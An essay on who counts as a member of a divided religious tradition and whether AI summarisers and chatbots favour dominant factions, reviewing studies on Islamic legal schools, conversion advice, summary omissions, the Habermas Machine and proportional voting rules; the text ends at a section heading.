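Communities abroad usually start with the home institution's authority, and problems arise when they depart from its rules. Theravada, the main form of Buddhism in Sri Lanka and Thailand, once had fully ordained nuns, but their order died out in Sri Lanka around the eleventh century. Under the monastic code, a new nun needs ordination from both nuns and monks, so many Theravada monks concluded that nobody could restart the line. Supporters of a revival answered that nuns in the Chinese tradition descend from the old Sri Lankan order and could help ordain new ones. They also cited a passage in which the Buddha lets monks ordain women by themselves. Sri Lankan women began receiving full ordination again in the late 1990s, but in Thailand a 1928 decree by the head of the monkhood still forbade monks to ordain women.

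Ajahn Brahm, a British-born monk, led Bodhinyana Monastery near Perth, a branch of the Thai monastery Wat Pa Pong. On 22 October 2009 he helped ordain four women there. Ten days later, monks of the Wat Pa Pong network met in Thailand and asked him to declare the ordination invalid. He refused, and they expelled his monastery from the network.

They had a reasonable complaint, since Bodhinyana had benefited from its connection with a famous lineage, and its abbot had acted on a question that affected every branch without first getting the elders' agreement. People in Australia also did not have to live with the consequences in Thailand. By the argument from free association, the network was entitled to end the connection.

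But the monastic code gives little support to the idea that communities abroad have less standing. The monks inside a marked boundary carry out formal acts, including ordinations, as a community, and each of them must take part or send his consent. This is a practical answer to the boundary problem because anyone can check who is inside. The Buddha also reduced the number of monks needed for an ordination from ten to five in outlying regions, where monks were scarce. If the ordination followed the code, distance from Thailand did not make it less valid. The network's authority to decide whether Bodhinyana remained a branch did not allow it to settle for all Buddhists whether the women were nuns.

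Language gives communities abroad an advantage that the code does not account for. In Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that many AI developers use for training, more than 40 per cent of pages are in English and less than 1 per cent are in Thai. Someone who asks a chatbot about ordaining nuns may therefore get arguments that come mainly from English-speaking monks. Among American monks, for example, Bhikkhu Bodhi has defended the revival, while Thanissaro Bhikkhu has argued that the ordinations are invalid. A summary could give both sides equal space and still leave out Thai elders, Thai women who had to travel to Sri Lanka for ordination, and the villagers who feed the monks.

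That is a reason to limit the weight of English texts, not to exclude the people who write them. Emigrants can also say things that would be risky to say at home. A drafting team could ask each community for a fixed number of contributions in its own language, so that ten essays from one Californian monastery would not count as ten communities. The team would still have to decide which communities to include.

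### People who have left

In the early 2010s Naftuli Moster, who grew up in a Hasidic Jewish family in Brooklyn, founded Yaffed, a group that campaigned for better secular teaching in New York's Hasidic schools. Many of the boys' schools taught English and maths for only a short part of the day, and stopped teaching them in the teenage years. In 2015, 52 former pupils, parents and former teachers complained to the city about 39 schools. Community leaders replied that the campaign's organisers had left Hasidic life and did not speak for the parents who chose these schools. In 2019 the city reported that only 2 of the 28 schools it had visited met the legal standard.

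The leaders had a point about aims. A Hasidic father may want a school to produce scholars of the Talmud and accept that his son will earn less. Someone who no longer values that scholarship will see only the lost income. But whether a school teaches maths is a question of fact, and leaving did not make Moster a worse witness to it. He may even have been freer to speak, since a parent who complains in public risks the child's place at school.

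Former members are an unrepresentative sample, though. Suppose 300 of a school's 1,000 graduates regret their education, and 60 of them leave the community along with 10 who are content. Then 86 per cent of the leavers regret it, compared with 26 per cent of those who stayed. Including the leavers in proportion to their numbers raises the overall figure only slightly, to 30 per cent, while relying on them alone nearly triples it. A designer should include former members but report their answers separately, and should not treat them as representing everyone who is afraid to speak.

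A tradition may also deny that anyone can leave. Oswald Rufeisen, a Polish Jew who saved hundreds of others from the Nazis, became a Catholic friar and later applied for Israeli citizenship as a Jew. The judges accepted that he was still a Jew under Jewish law, but in 1962 they ruled against him by four to one because an ordinary Jew would not call a friar a Jew. A designer who treated every Jewish convert to Catholicism as a former member would have contradicted both Jewish law and Rufeisen's own view of himself.

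### Three policies

A designer who needs one rule for all these people could count everyone who identifies with the tradition, count only those whom the others recognise, or treat each branch as a separate community.

Self-identification would include the Ahmadis, the Reform convert and both groups of Anglicans. It would also include Messianic Jews, who believe that Jesus is the Messiah. Many of them call themselves Jews, but every major Jewish denomination rejects their movement as a form of Judaism. If enough of them joined a consultation, a program might report that Jews are divided over whether Jesus is the Messiah, which most Jews would consider absurd. Supporters of the affinity principle argue that membership is partly a relationship with other members, so nobody can establish it alone. An online campaign could also enrol thousands of people who had never attended a service.

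Requiring recognition by other members would prevent this, but someone has to choose which members to start with. Reform rabbis accept Orthodox conversions, but Orthodox rabbis do not accept Reform ones. A designer who starts with Reform Jews and adds everyone they recognise will therefore include Orthodox converts, while one who starts with Orthodox Jews will leave out Reform converts. Requiring recognition by every branch would give the strictest branch a veto, and requiring it from only one would let even a small branch admit anyone. Under any of these rules, people whom all the others agree to exclude, such as the Ahmadis, have no way to appeal.

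Treating each branch as a separate community avoids choosing between rival claims to the name, and gives a small branch its own statement. But neither side in the Anglican dispute accepts that there are two Anglican communions, so the designer would declare a division that both deny. GSFA members would have to choose a side, as would a parish that assents to the Jerusalem Declaration and stays in the Church of England. This policy also gives each branch's leaders more control over what counts as its view. A Nigerian Anglican who supports same-sex marriage, or an American one who opposes it, may be part of a substantial minority in the whole tradition but barely be noticed in their own branch. The policy would also give factions a reason to split off, because each new branch would get its own statement.

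Of the three, self-identification is the least harmful for collecting views, provided the drafting team records each person's branch and which other branches recognise it. Readers who think Messianic Jews don't belong can then set their answers aside, which is easier than obtaining answers the team never collected. Self-identification is a poor rule for deciding who votes, because votes are much harder to separate once they have been added together.

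A wide roster may drive some people away, even if it is used only to collect views. Gafcon's office-holders refuse to attend Canterbury's meetings because they think sitting down with the other side endorses its teaching. A written consultation reduces that problem, since people can answer without meeting or taking communion together. Some will still refuse to take part if their words will appear in the same document as their opponents'.

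## Do AI tools favour the dominant faction and entrench it?

Opponents who agree to appear in the same document still depend on whoever, or whatever, turns their words into a summary. If a program does it, critics may fear that it will repeat the views of the faction that already dominates, and that members will come to treat those views as the tradition's own. The argument has four premises:

1. AI models lean towards the positions of some factions.
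2. When models summarise what members say, they thin out minority views.
3. Members and officials rely on the result.
4. The result enters the record that later rounds of deliberation and later models draw on.

If all four are true, a faction with an early advantage gains more of the record each round without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a minority view makes up 20 per cent of the record and each summary cuts its share by a tenth. If every round starts from the last summary, the view falls to about 7 per cent after ten rounds. If every round instead starts again from what members say, its share is 18 per cent in every summary.

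Even then, the premises don't quite lead to the conclusion. A model could lean towards a faction that has little power. The dominant faction could also be the minority whose views a summary underrepresents, since lay Catholics far outnumber bishops. In a diocese where most respondents reject a moral teaching, a program that underrepresented minority views would mostly underrepresent the bishop's.

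### Which school of law does a chatbot follow?

Islamic law is a good area for testing whether AI tools favour one school, because the four main Sunni schools disagree but accept one another as valid. In *IslamicMMLU*, Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues (2026) used AI models to turn an encyclopedia of the four schools, by the Egyptian scholar Abd al-Rahman al-Jaziri, into a large set of multiple-choice questions. In 800 of them, all four answers are correct, one for each school. One question asks whether a woman who has been married before may marry without a guardian. The marriage is valid according to the Hanafi answer but not according to the other three.

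The researchers hid the names of the schools, shuffled the answers and told 26 models to reply with a single letter. A model with no preference would choose each school's answer about 200 times, and Gemini 3 Flash came close to that. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 35.6 per cent of the time, and models built for Arabic chose the Hanafi answer 32 to 33 per cent of the time.

The significance tests don't fit these figures. Abdelaal and colleagues used a chi-squared test, which measures how far the four counts are from 200 each. Because they ran 26 tests, they set a strict threshold, which works out at a chi-squared value of about 15. They report that only Claude Opus 4.5 passed, with 16.06. But 35.6 per cent of 800 is 285 answers. Even if GPT-5.1 split its other 515 answers evenly, which gives the lowest possible value, the result is

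(285 − 200)² / 200 + 3 × (171.7 − 200)² / 200 ≈ 48.

A 32 per cent share for the Hanafi school would give at least 21, so the Arabic models should have passed too. Both sets of figures could be right if GPT-5.1 gave usable answers to fewer than about 250 of the questions, but the researchers don't report how many it did. Until someone resolves the conflict, the results are reasonable evidence that models differ, but they don't reliably show how strongly any one model leans.

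The design also has weaknesses. In the question about the guardian, three of the four options reject the marriage in slightly different words, so a model that rejects it may be choosing a phrasing rather than a school. GPT-5.1 also drafted the questions, and it may prefer some of its own phrasings. The test allows only a single-letter answer, whereas a student who asks a chatbot an ordinary question can get all four schools' views at once.

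Even a real preference for Hanbali answers would not always favour the dominant faction. The Hanbali school has the fewest followers of the four Sunni schools, but the Saudi state backs it and has long paid to spread its scholars' works abroad. A preference for Hanbali answers would reinforce official opinion in Riyadh, but it would go against the dominant view in a Nahdlatul Ulama boarding school in East Java, where teachers use mainly Shafi'i books.

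The entrenchment argument is harder to apply to the Arabic models. Abdelaal and colleagues suggest that these models favour Hanafi answers because Hanafi law predominates in the Gulf, where much of their training data may come from. But the models come from Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where the Hanbali and Maliki schools have been more influential. If the figures are right, the models favour a school that has had less influence in the states that sponsored them.

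A model can also favour a school by giving its rulings more accurately. In *Sacred or Synthetic?*, Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025) asked six models 120 questions about worship and family life, in English and in Arabic, and told them which school's ruling to give. The table shows the results for one of them, GPT-4o. The open-answer columns give the percentage of its rulings that were fully correct. The last column gives its accuracy on those multiple-choice questions from Abdelaal and colleagues' test that had a single right answer.

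| School | English, open answers | Arabic, open answers | Arabic, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanafi | 56 | 30 | 76 |
| Hanbali | 49 | 28 | 84 |
| Shafi'i | 41 | 29 | 78 |
| Maliki | 37 | 26 | 77 |

In English, a Hanafi user was much more likely to get a correct ruling than a Maliki user. Atif and colleagues suspect this is because the web has more Hanafi text. The answer key may also have contributed. They knew the Hanafi school best and corrected errors they noticed in the key, so its Hanafi entries may be more accurate than the rest. In Arabic the gap nearly disappeared, and on the multiple-choice questions accuracy was lowest for the Hanafi school. The same model can therefore seem to favour different schools depending on the language and the form of the test. Some newer models showed smaller gaps on the multiple-choice questions, but others didn't. Gemini 3 Flash scored between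 87 and 92 per cent for every school, while Claude Opus 4.5 ranged from 70 to 79 per cent.

Neither test could detect whether a model leaves out views that are missing from the test itself, which is a more serious kind of exclusion. Both cover only the four Sunni schools, so a model could treat those schools fairly, score perfectly and never mention Shi'ite law. Al-Jaziri's book also leaves out many minority opinions within the schools and all recent reasoning by living scholars, so the answers could not have included the 2022 ruling by KUPI's Indonesian reformers against female circumcision.

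### Advice on changing religion

Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, tested whether AI models favour some religions, or some branches of a religion, over others. They wrote to 20 models, posing as a user who had belonged to one group for a lifetime and now felt drawn to another. The 14 groups, which included atheists and agnostics, gave 14 × 13 = 182 possible changes. GPT-5.4 rated each reply from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). On a sample of 28 replies, its ratings agreed closely with those of six people.

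All 20 models were more supportive of joining the Catholic Church than of leaving it, and more supportive of leaving the Jehovah's Witnesses than of joining them. Replies could differ sharply when the researchers swapped the two religions in a question. Grok 4.20 told a Catholic drawn to Buddhism not to rush, a reply that scored 2, but told a Buddhist drawn to Catholicism that the attraction might be what Christians call grace, which scored 7.

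Moves between Sunni and Shi'ite Islam are especially relevant to a dispute within a tradition. The researchers tested them in both directions, but their paper mostly gives averages for each group, and its examples of individual pairs don't include this one. On average, the models treated joining and leaving either branch about equally. That could hide strong leans in opposite directions, as it did for Buddhism, which some models clearly favoured and others clearly disfavoured. The averages therefore can't show whether any model nudges Sunnis towards Shi'ism or Shi'ites towards Sunnism, though the underlying data, which the researchers published separately, might.

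The examples from Christianity are more informative. GPT-5.4's reply to a Protestant drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses scored 2, while its reply to a Protestant drawn to Orthodox Christianity, an extra example outside the 182, scored 5. The first reply warned about shunning and pressure to conform, and suggested comparing the Witnesses' teachings with early Christian belief and reading mainstream Christian critiques. The warning about shunning is fair, because Witnesses do cut off many people who leave, and a former member would probably want the user to know. Israelsen and colleagues avoid calling the differences bias partly for this reason. But advising the user to judge the Witnesses by mainstream Christianity favours the larger churches in the dispute over who teaches what the first Christians believed.

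Size doesn't explain the overall pattern, however. Sikhs and Bahá'ís, two fairly small communities, were among the most favoured groups along with Catholics.

### What summaries leave out

A deliberation aid that sorts members' own words has less room to add a model's opinions, but it can still leave out some of the members' opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduced DeliberationBank, a collection of opinions Americans wrote on ten public questions and people's ratings of AI summaries. To study minorities, the researchers gathered another 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, about tariffs and how AI had changed people's lives. Eighteen models wrote summaries, and a smaller model trained on the human ratings scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

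The researchers identified minorities in two ways. They asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and they used an algorithm to flag the 10% of opinions that were most unusual for their side or topic. People who felt they were in a minority scored up to 0.08 lower than the others on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI. The flagged opinions scored about 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed a difference of only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the gaps. The largest gap, 0.08, is slightly bigger than the difference between the average overall scores of the best and worst models, which was about 0.07.

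The two methods identified almost entirely different people, with an overlap of less than 10 per cent. One person felt unusual for being unsure about tariffs, though many others were unsure too. Another, who argued that tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race, did not feel unusual. A designer who protected only the people identified by one method would miss most of those identified by the other.

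Neither group is a faction either. Members of a faction share a position and usually know that they do. The algorithm flags opinions that have few close neighbours, so if 50 reformers sent in similar statements, it might not flag any of them. The study shows that summaries lose some unusual opinions, but an organised minority might fare better or worse than scattered individuals.

The gaps themselves may be unreliable, because the scoring model agreed only moderately with human ratings (a correlation of about 0.48) and might give rare opinions low scores simply because they are rare. The comparison with random groups can't rule that out. The researchers also had no human-written summaries to compare with the models'. In the Synod on Synodality, dioceses and bishops' conferences reduced thousands of contributions to a few pages, and they must have lost unusual views too. To show that AI makes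 the problem worse, someone would have to give the same contributions to a program and a human secretary and compare their summaries.

Parliamentary speeches are closer to the debates of a religious assembly. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates. They asked another model to work out from each summary what each speaker had said, and compared its answers with the original speeches. Most models covered speakers in the middle of a debate worst, and two small models left many of them out. The summaries also represented speakers of less widely used languages less accurately.

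Most of the models covered left-of-centre parties best, although the largest group in the parliament was centre-right. This is evidence against the idea that a model always favours the largest group. The same lean in a church might favour reformers over bishops, but that is a guess, because a party's position on public spending is a poor guide to a believer's position on doctrine.

A program that neglects the middle of a session can favour one side regardless of the opinions expressed. If bishops open and close every session and lay people speak in between, the bishops will benefit. Telling the models to give every speaker equal attention did not fix the problem. Summarising each speech separately before combining them reduced it but did not remove the differences between parties. AI need not neglect dissent, however. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which drafts group statements, gave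 critics' objections a prominent place in its revisions.

### When models stand in for members

A designer might want to fill gaps in a roster with simulated people, such as a delegation from mainland China, which had none in Bangkok. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) shows one way this could go wrong. In the original experiment, small groups of people discussed a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao replaced each person with an AI agent that started from that person's first answer, and let the agents discuss the puzzle.

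Of the 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken, 51 per cent ended in full agreement, compared with 85 per cent of the AI groups, or 96 per cent when the model used its reasoning mode. Agreement was also a poor sign that an AI group was right. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with ordinary words, nearly all the groups in reasoning mode still agreed, but 74 per cent of them agreed on a wrong answer.

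The result may be different for a moral dispute. Shao also tried the method on a classroom discussion in Japan about the ethics of using AI in hiring, with 20 people in five groups. There the agents changed their initial opinions less than the people did, so the simulation understated agreement. The trial was too small to be conclusive, but its subject was closer to a religious dispute than a card puzzle is. Simulated members could make a tradition look more united or more divided than it is. Neither result applies directly to a tool that only sorts what real people have written.

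### Do members and officials rely on the output?

There is very little evidence from inside traditions. Students at Al-Rifa'ie 2 check a chatbot's passages in the books, in line with NU's 2023 ruling, and the Bangkok drafters checked their program's output before the participants amended the draft. These cases suggest that people use AI and also check it. But the evidence from Al-Rifa'ie 2 comes from interviews with ten people at one school, and the evidence from Bangkok comes from the organisers' own account, so neither reliably shows what people do when they aren't being observed.

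Checking is also much better at catching inventions than omissions. A student who looks up a quotation will find out if a chatbot made it up, but the check won't show her a passage the chatbot left out. The party differences that Cunningham and colleagues found were mostly omissions. The summaries left out more of what some parties had said, but did not misreport those parties much more than others. A drafter who checked every sentence of a summary against the speeches could find no errors and still miss the imbalance.

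The larger the consultation, the harder it is to check for omissions. Drafters can reread the notes of 80 people, but if a diocese receives 20,000 replies, the program saves time only because nobody rereads them all.

Experiments outside religion show that AI can influence people without their noticing much. In a 2023 study by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, about 1,500 people wrote about whether social media was good for society, some of them with an AI writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant affected what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Israelsen and colleagues cite similar work on legal and financial advice, which some people followed even when it contradicted what they already knew. Israelsen and colleagues did not test whether anyone changed their religion, or even their mind, after reading the replies the team collected.

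Officials may also rely on AI selectively. A bishop who likes a summary has little reason to question it, while one who dislikes it can ask his staff to recheck the contributions. Lay participants usually have neither the staff nor access to the other contributions. Over time, officials would correct the mistakes that hurt them and leave the ones that helped, which would favour the dominant faction even if the mistakes were random.

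### Does the output enter the later record?

At least one tradition has already used an AI program in its deliberation. The Asian text from Bangkok went to Rome, where the synod's organisers used it and the other continents' texts to prepare the working document for the October 2023 assembly. People had amended and approved the Asian text several times by then, so a researcher tracing the program's influence would need its original output and would have to follow each theme through every draft.

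The way new models are made also provides indirect evidence. For *SAHM*, Elbadry, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected fatwas on financial questions from 13 official websites in seven Arab countries. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite the fatwas as short questions and answers, and two Arabic speakers checked a tenth of the results. They then trained three Arabic models on their collection, including nearly 10,000 of these pairs.

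The rewriting kept the legal reasoning and Qur'anic quotations but removed the scholars' names. A user asking about a lease may not care who gave the answer, but it matters a great deal in a dispute about authority, since most Sunni jurists would count a qualified scholar's view towards a consensus and ignore a layman's. Using official websites also left out scholars without a government's approval. Elbadry and colleagues were building a test of financial reasoning, not a tool for a religious forum, but their work shows how easily AI-edited rulings can become training material.

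Tests can also influence which account of a tradition becomes standard. If developers adjust their models to do well on the questions by Abdelaal and colleagues, al-Jaziri's account of the four schools, including its omissions, will become the standard one without any scholar ruling that it deserves to be.

Whether such losses build up depends on what happens to the older material. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the previous one's output, and found that rare content disappeared first. The same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models did not keep getting worse if the original human text stayed in the training data alongside the new text. Most religious traditions preserve their old books carefully, so a classical minority opinion that is already in print is fairly safe. But a wife's account of an unregistered marriage could be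 lost if the summary leaves it out, because there may be no other written record of it.

### Could AI weaken the officials instead?

Religious scholars have long drawn some of their authority from being able to find and read texts that other people couldn't. The historian Francis Robinson argued that Muslim scholars in nineteenth-century India took up printing to defend their religion but weakened their own position, because believers could now read religious books without a teacher. A chatbot does more of a teacher's work than a printed book, since it can find, translate and explain a passage.

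This could help the people whom officials exclude for lack of learning, the usual reason for keeping women out of NU's legal forum. When Fatayat argued against female circumcision in 2010, its representatives had at most ten minutes. A woman preparing the same case today could ask a chatbot which scholars had doubted the saying of the Prophet that the other side relied on, check the passages, and bring them with her.

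Some of the evidence on leans also supports this side. The models that Israelsen and colleagues tested were on average supportive of a user's wish to change religion, except for the Claude models, which tended to be discouraging. Few officials would want their members to get that support. If the leftward lean in the European Parliament appeared in a synod, it would be more likely to annoy a conservative hierarchy than to help it.

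Access to texts through an AI tool helps a critic only if the tool gets them right. In the Arabic test by Atif and colleagues, even the best models gave a fully correct ruling only 28 per cent of the time. A critic who repeats a false ruling in front of trained scholars will lose the argument and probably some credibility, while a scholar who gets the same answer is more likely to notice the mistake. The best of the newer models tested by Abdelaal and colleagues answered 89 per cent of the legal questions correctly, but the questions were multiple-choice, and it is easier to recognise a ruling among four options than to produce one.

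People with the better argument may still have no right to decide. Hindun Anisah and her colleagues in Jepara had a well-prepared case against unregistered marriage and still had to sit in silence while the men debated the issue. AI would have helped them prepare, but it would not have given them a say in the debate. AI is more likely to reduce officials' advantage in finding texts than their power to make rulings.

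Officials can also build their own tools, as NU's scholars recommended in 2023. A system that drew only on authorised scholars would give members easier access to the sources but narrow the range they saw. A woman looking for arguments against an official ruling would have more success with a commercial chatbot.

### How far the evidence goes

In these studies, models treat factions and branches unequally, but which ones they favour varies with the model, the language and the question. AI summaries lose some unusual opinions, though perhaps no more than human summaries do. The studies don't show that AI generally favours the dominant faction. The rest of the entrenchment argument depends on AI output changing what members believe or what the record contains, and there is too little evidence that it does.

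None of these studies tested a tradition's own deliberation. They used exam questions, invented users, American opinions about tariffs, a card puzzle and parliamentary speeches. Entrenchment is still a serious possibility where the dominant faction chooses the texts, runs the program and approves the summary. The faction would then have most of its advantage regardless of the model's leanings.

A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could reconstruct the arguments on both sides of NU's 2010 debate on female circumcision and have several models and several human secretaries summarise them. Members of Fatayat, and scholars who supported the ruling, could then say whether each summary stated their case fairly, without knowing who or what had written it. Other NU members could each give their opinion before and after reading one summary. If the AI summaries lost more of Fatayat's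 case than the secretaries' did, and readers moved further towards the majority as a result, that would be evidence for the first three premises. To test the fourth, the researchers would have to run a second round that started from the summaries.

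## Can a selection rule protect minorities whoever is on the roster?

If AI summaries lose some minority views, a designer can write better instructions for the model or adopt a selection rule that makes certain losses impossible. Voting researchers have proposed several such rules. They are attractive for a divided tradition partly because they can protect any large enough group of people who agree with one another, without anyone having to name the group first or decide whether it deserves protection.

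The protection a selection rule can guarantee depends on how many texts the tool chooses. Some tools produce a single *group statement*, a text meant to express what the members can agree on. Others pick a handful of members' own statements to represent the range of opinion. If a tool picks five statements, a minority can reasonably ask for one of them. When there is only one group statement, a minority can't expect to write it alone, but it can ask for a way to rule out the texts it finds hardest to accept.

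### The Habermas Machine

The best-known tool for writing group statements is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Its name comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of about five. The groups discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A round took about 15 minutes and went like this:

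1. Each member privately wrote a short opinion, usually with reasons.
2. A language model wrote 16 candidate statements based on the opinions. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the program held a simulated election with the predicted rankings and kept the winner.
3. The program ran step 2 four times, which gave four finalists. The members ranked these themselves, and another election picked one.
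4. Each member privately wrote a critique of the winning statement.
5. The program used the critiques to produce revised statements, and the members ranked those.
6. The members chose between the first winner and the revised one.

Members preferred the program's first statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were participants who had some training and could earn a bonus, not professionals. Members preferred the revised statement to the first one in about two-thirds of the final choices.

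The researchers also measured how much minority opinions counted in the statements. They placed every opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree", and calculated which mixture of majority and minority opinions best matched each statement. Minorities averaged 29 per cent of the members, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to their numbers. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. Tessler and colleagues think that the first statement tends to appeal to the majority, which prompts the minority to object, and that the revision then moves towards the minority.

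This is encouraging, but we can learn little about a statement's content from its position on a line. A statement can move towards the middle by including the minority's reasons or by becoming vaguer. Members' own opinions also moved more often towards the larger side. In rounds that began with a disagreement, the majority grew 29 to 32 per cent of the time and the minority 20 to 26 per cent. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, reviews critics who argue that members' approval is not enough to show that a deliberation went well, and that members should also be able to trace and contest how a tool has used their words.

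The gain from 0.29 to 0.36 came from the critiques, so it depends on having someone there to write them. If a diocese invites only Catholics who accept a teaching, nobody will object to a first statement that endorses it. Tessler and colleagues recognise this, and say that anyone using the tool for real decisions should carefully select participants who represent a balanced range of stakeholders. That advice is hard to follow in a tradition that disagrees about who its stakeholders are.

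### An objection to the voting rule

The Habermas Machine combines rankings by the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs. Its designers chose this kind of method so that nearly identical statements could not split the vote. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object that the method is majoritarian. If more than half the members put the same statement first, it wins, however much everyone else dislikes it. On a roster of 60 traditionalists and 40 other members, the traditionalists can choose every winning statement as long as they agree among themselves. The minority weights in the British experiments were averages, so they don't guarantee anything to a particular minority in a particular group.

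Chooi and colleagues also think the protection against vote-splitting can do harm. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements, which the members consider interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, it wins, because the method treats the 99 neutral statements much as if they were one.

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), the program's designers, Tessler, Evans and colleagues, concede that a different voting rule could give minorities more influence. They also identify two problems that a new rule would not solve. The candidate statements may include nothing that some members want, and the model that predicts rankings may wrongly predict the preferences of people who don't write standard English. Both problems matter because the program discards 60 of its 64 candidates before any member sees them. In an Asian synod,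 where many delegates write in a second language, the program could discard a statement they would have liked before they had a chance to vote on it.

One remedy is to let more people propose candidates. In a later design, *Habermolt* (2026), each participant has an AI agent that can add a candidate if it judges that an important position is missing. This reduces the central model's influence, but people who aren't participants have no agent to add candidates for them.

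In larger groups, whether a minority's view is heard can also depend on where its members sit. To reach a statement for 1,000 people, the designers suggest seating them at 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two more rounds. Members could inspect the text at every level. If 200 reformers are spread evenly, there are two at each table and their case may not appear in any table's statement, whereas if they sit together they fill 20 tables. The organisers in Bangkok faced a similar choice when they mixed the small groups and took one summary from each.

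### Statements that every cluster approves

On Polis, a platform Taiwan has used to consult the public on rules for ride-sharing, participants submit short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's. The main list shows the statements with the most support. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022), in *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, point out that if 51 per cent of people agree with one set of statements and 49 per cent with another, only the first set will appear. Polis therefore has a second procedure, which groups participants who vote alike into clusters and looks at each cluster separately.

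In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, used the clusters to write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a language model. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how they asked 1,002 American adults what rules an AI should follow. The participants submitted 1,127 statements, which the team reduced to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive material and requests that training could not meet. The participants' votes formed two clusters, one nearly twice the size of the other. The team then scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two clusters that agreed with it:

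score = (share of cluster A that agrees) × (share of cluster B that agrees)

A statement supported by 90 per cent of one cluster and 80 per cent of the other scores 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. If nobody in one cluster agrees, the score is zero, even if everyone in the other does. The team chose 0.723 only so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as the one Anthropic already used.

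Some statements failed because few people liked them, including one that AI should be an ordained minister. Others failed because the clusters disagreed, including one that the AI should put the common good above individual rights and one that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. The team dropped both, so a reader of the finished constitution would not know that the participants were divided on the question.

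That may be acceptable in a list of principles nearly everyone accepts. In a religious dispute, the same test would drop both "women may issue rulings" and "only men may issue rulings". It would treat the two sides alike, but the existing rule would stay in force, and a report that left out the disagreement would suit the people who like that rule.

The clusters also depend on who takes part. Huang and colleagues screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because the answers in their pilot had been poor, so those people could not form a cluster or influence one. A cluster can keep a statement out by rejecting it, but a small branch whose members vote partly like everyone else may never form its own cluster. If officials remove most of a cluster's members from the roster, the rest may be grouped into another cluster.

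### Justified representation

A guarantee called *justified representation* needs no clusters. Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014), in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, proposed it for elections in which voters approve as many candidates as they like. It works equally well for choosing statements. Suppose a tool chooses *k* statements to represent *n* members. If the members divided the statements evenly, each group of *n*/*k* people would get one. The guarantee is therefore:

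*In any group of at least n/k members who all approve one statement, at least one member approves something the tool has chosen.*

The tool can always meet this condition by picking the statement that the most members approve, setting those members aside, and repeating with the remaining members until it has *k* statements. Suppose this procedure left out *n*/*k* people who all approved some statement. The tool could have picked that statement at every step, so at least *n*/*k* of the remaining members must have approved each statement it picked instead. After *k* steps, the tool would have satisfied all *n* members, which contradicts the assumption that some were left out.

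Suppose a roster of 100 has 60 traditionalists, 25 reformers and 15 members of a breakaway branch, and a tool chooses five statements. If it picks the five most popular, and the traditionalists all approve the same five, those five fill the list. Justified representation requires that in any group of at least 20 people (100/5) who all approve the same statement, at least one approves something on the final list. So if all 25 reformers approve a statement that women may issue rulings, at least six of them must approve something on the list. With five or fewer, the remaining reformers would be a group of at least 20 who agree on a statement but approve nothing on the list. The branch has only 15 members, so it has no guarantee unless at least five other people approve a statement that all its members approve.

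Even with this guarantee, the other 19 reformers might approve nothing on the list, a weakness that *Individual Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2021) addresses by considering each voter separately. The list also doesn't have to include anything about women. If every reformer approves "we should pray for one another", choosing that statement satisfies the guarantee, and the other four statements can all be traditionalist. A designer still has to read the list to find out whether it includes a minority's disputed position.

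Researchers have tried to strengthen the guarantee. Aziz and colleagues defined an extended version, in which a group that is twice the minimum size and agrees on two statements must include someone who approves two of the chosen statements. They also considered stricter conditions, but showed that for some sets of votes no selection can meet them. *Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2026) returns to these conditions. In another variant, each chosen statement must represent roughly the same number of people, so the statement about prayer could count for only 20 of the 100 members.

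Some evidence suggests that rules of this kind work in practice. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, compared several rules on real discussions about protests among up to about 300 Americans. When only two or three opinions could be chosen, rules designed for justified representation usually left fewer people without a selected opinion they approved of than a rule that favored agreement across political groups. The advantage was less consistent with longer lists. A model had filled in many of the votes, but the results were similar for a British citizens' assembly with complete votes.

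The rule based on agreement across groups also required information about each participant's politics. In a tradition, someone would have to label people as reformers or traditionalists, and many would reject the label. Justified representation avoids this problem because it uses only the votes.

The guarantee depends on having enough votes. In Taiwan's ride-sharing consultation, the average participant voted on about 11 of the 197 statements, so a tool might never detect that 20 people would all have approved the same one. Halpern and colleagues prove that a platform that decides in advance which statements to show each person would, in the worst case, need an impractical number of participants. They instead use early votes to decide what later participants see. This makes the guarantee at least approximately achievable, but gives early voters some influence over everyone else's choices.

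### The proportional veto core

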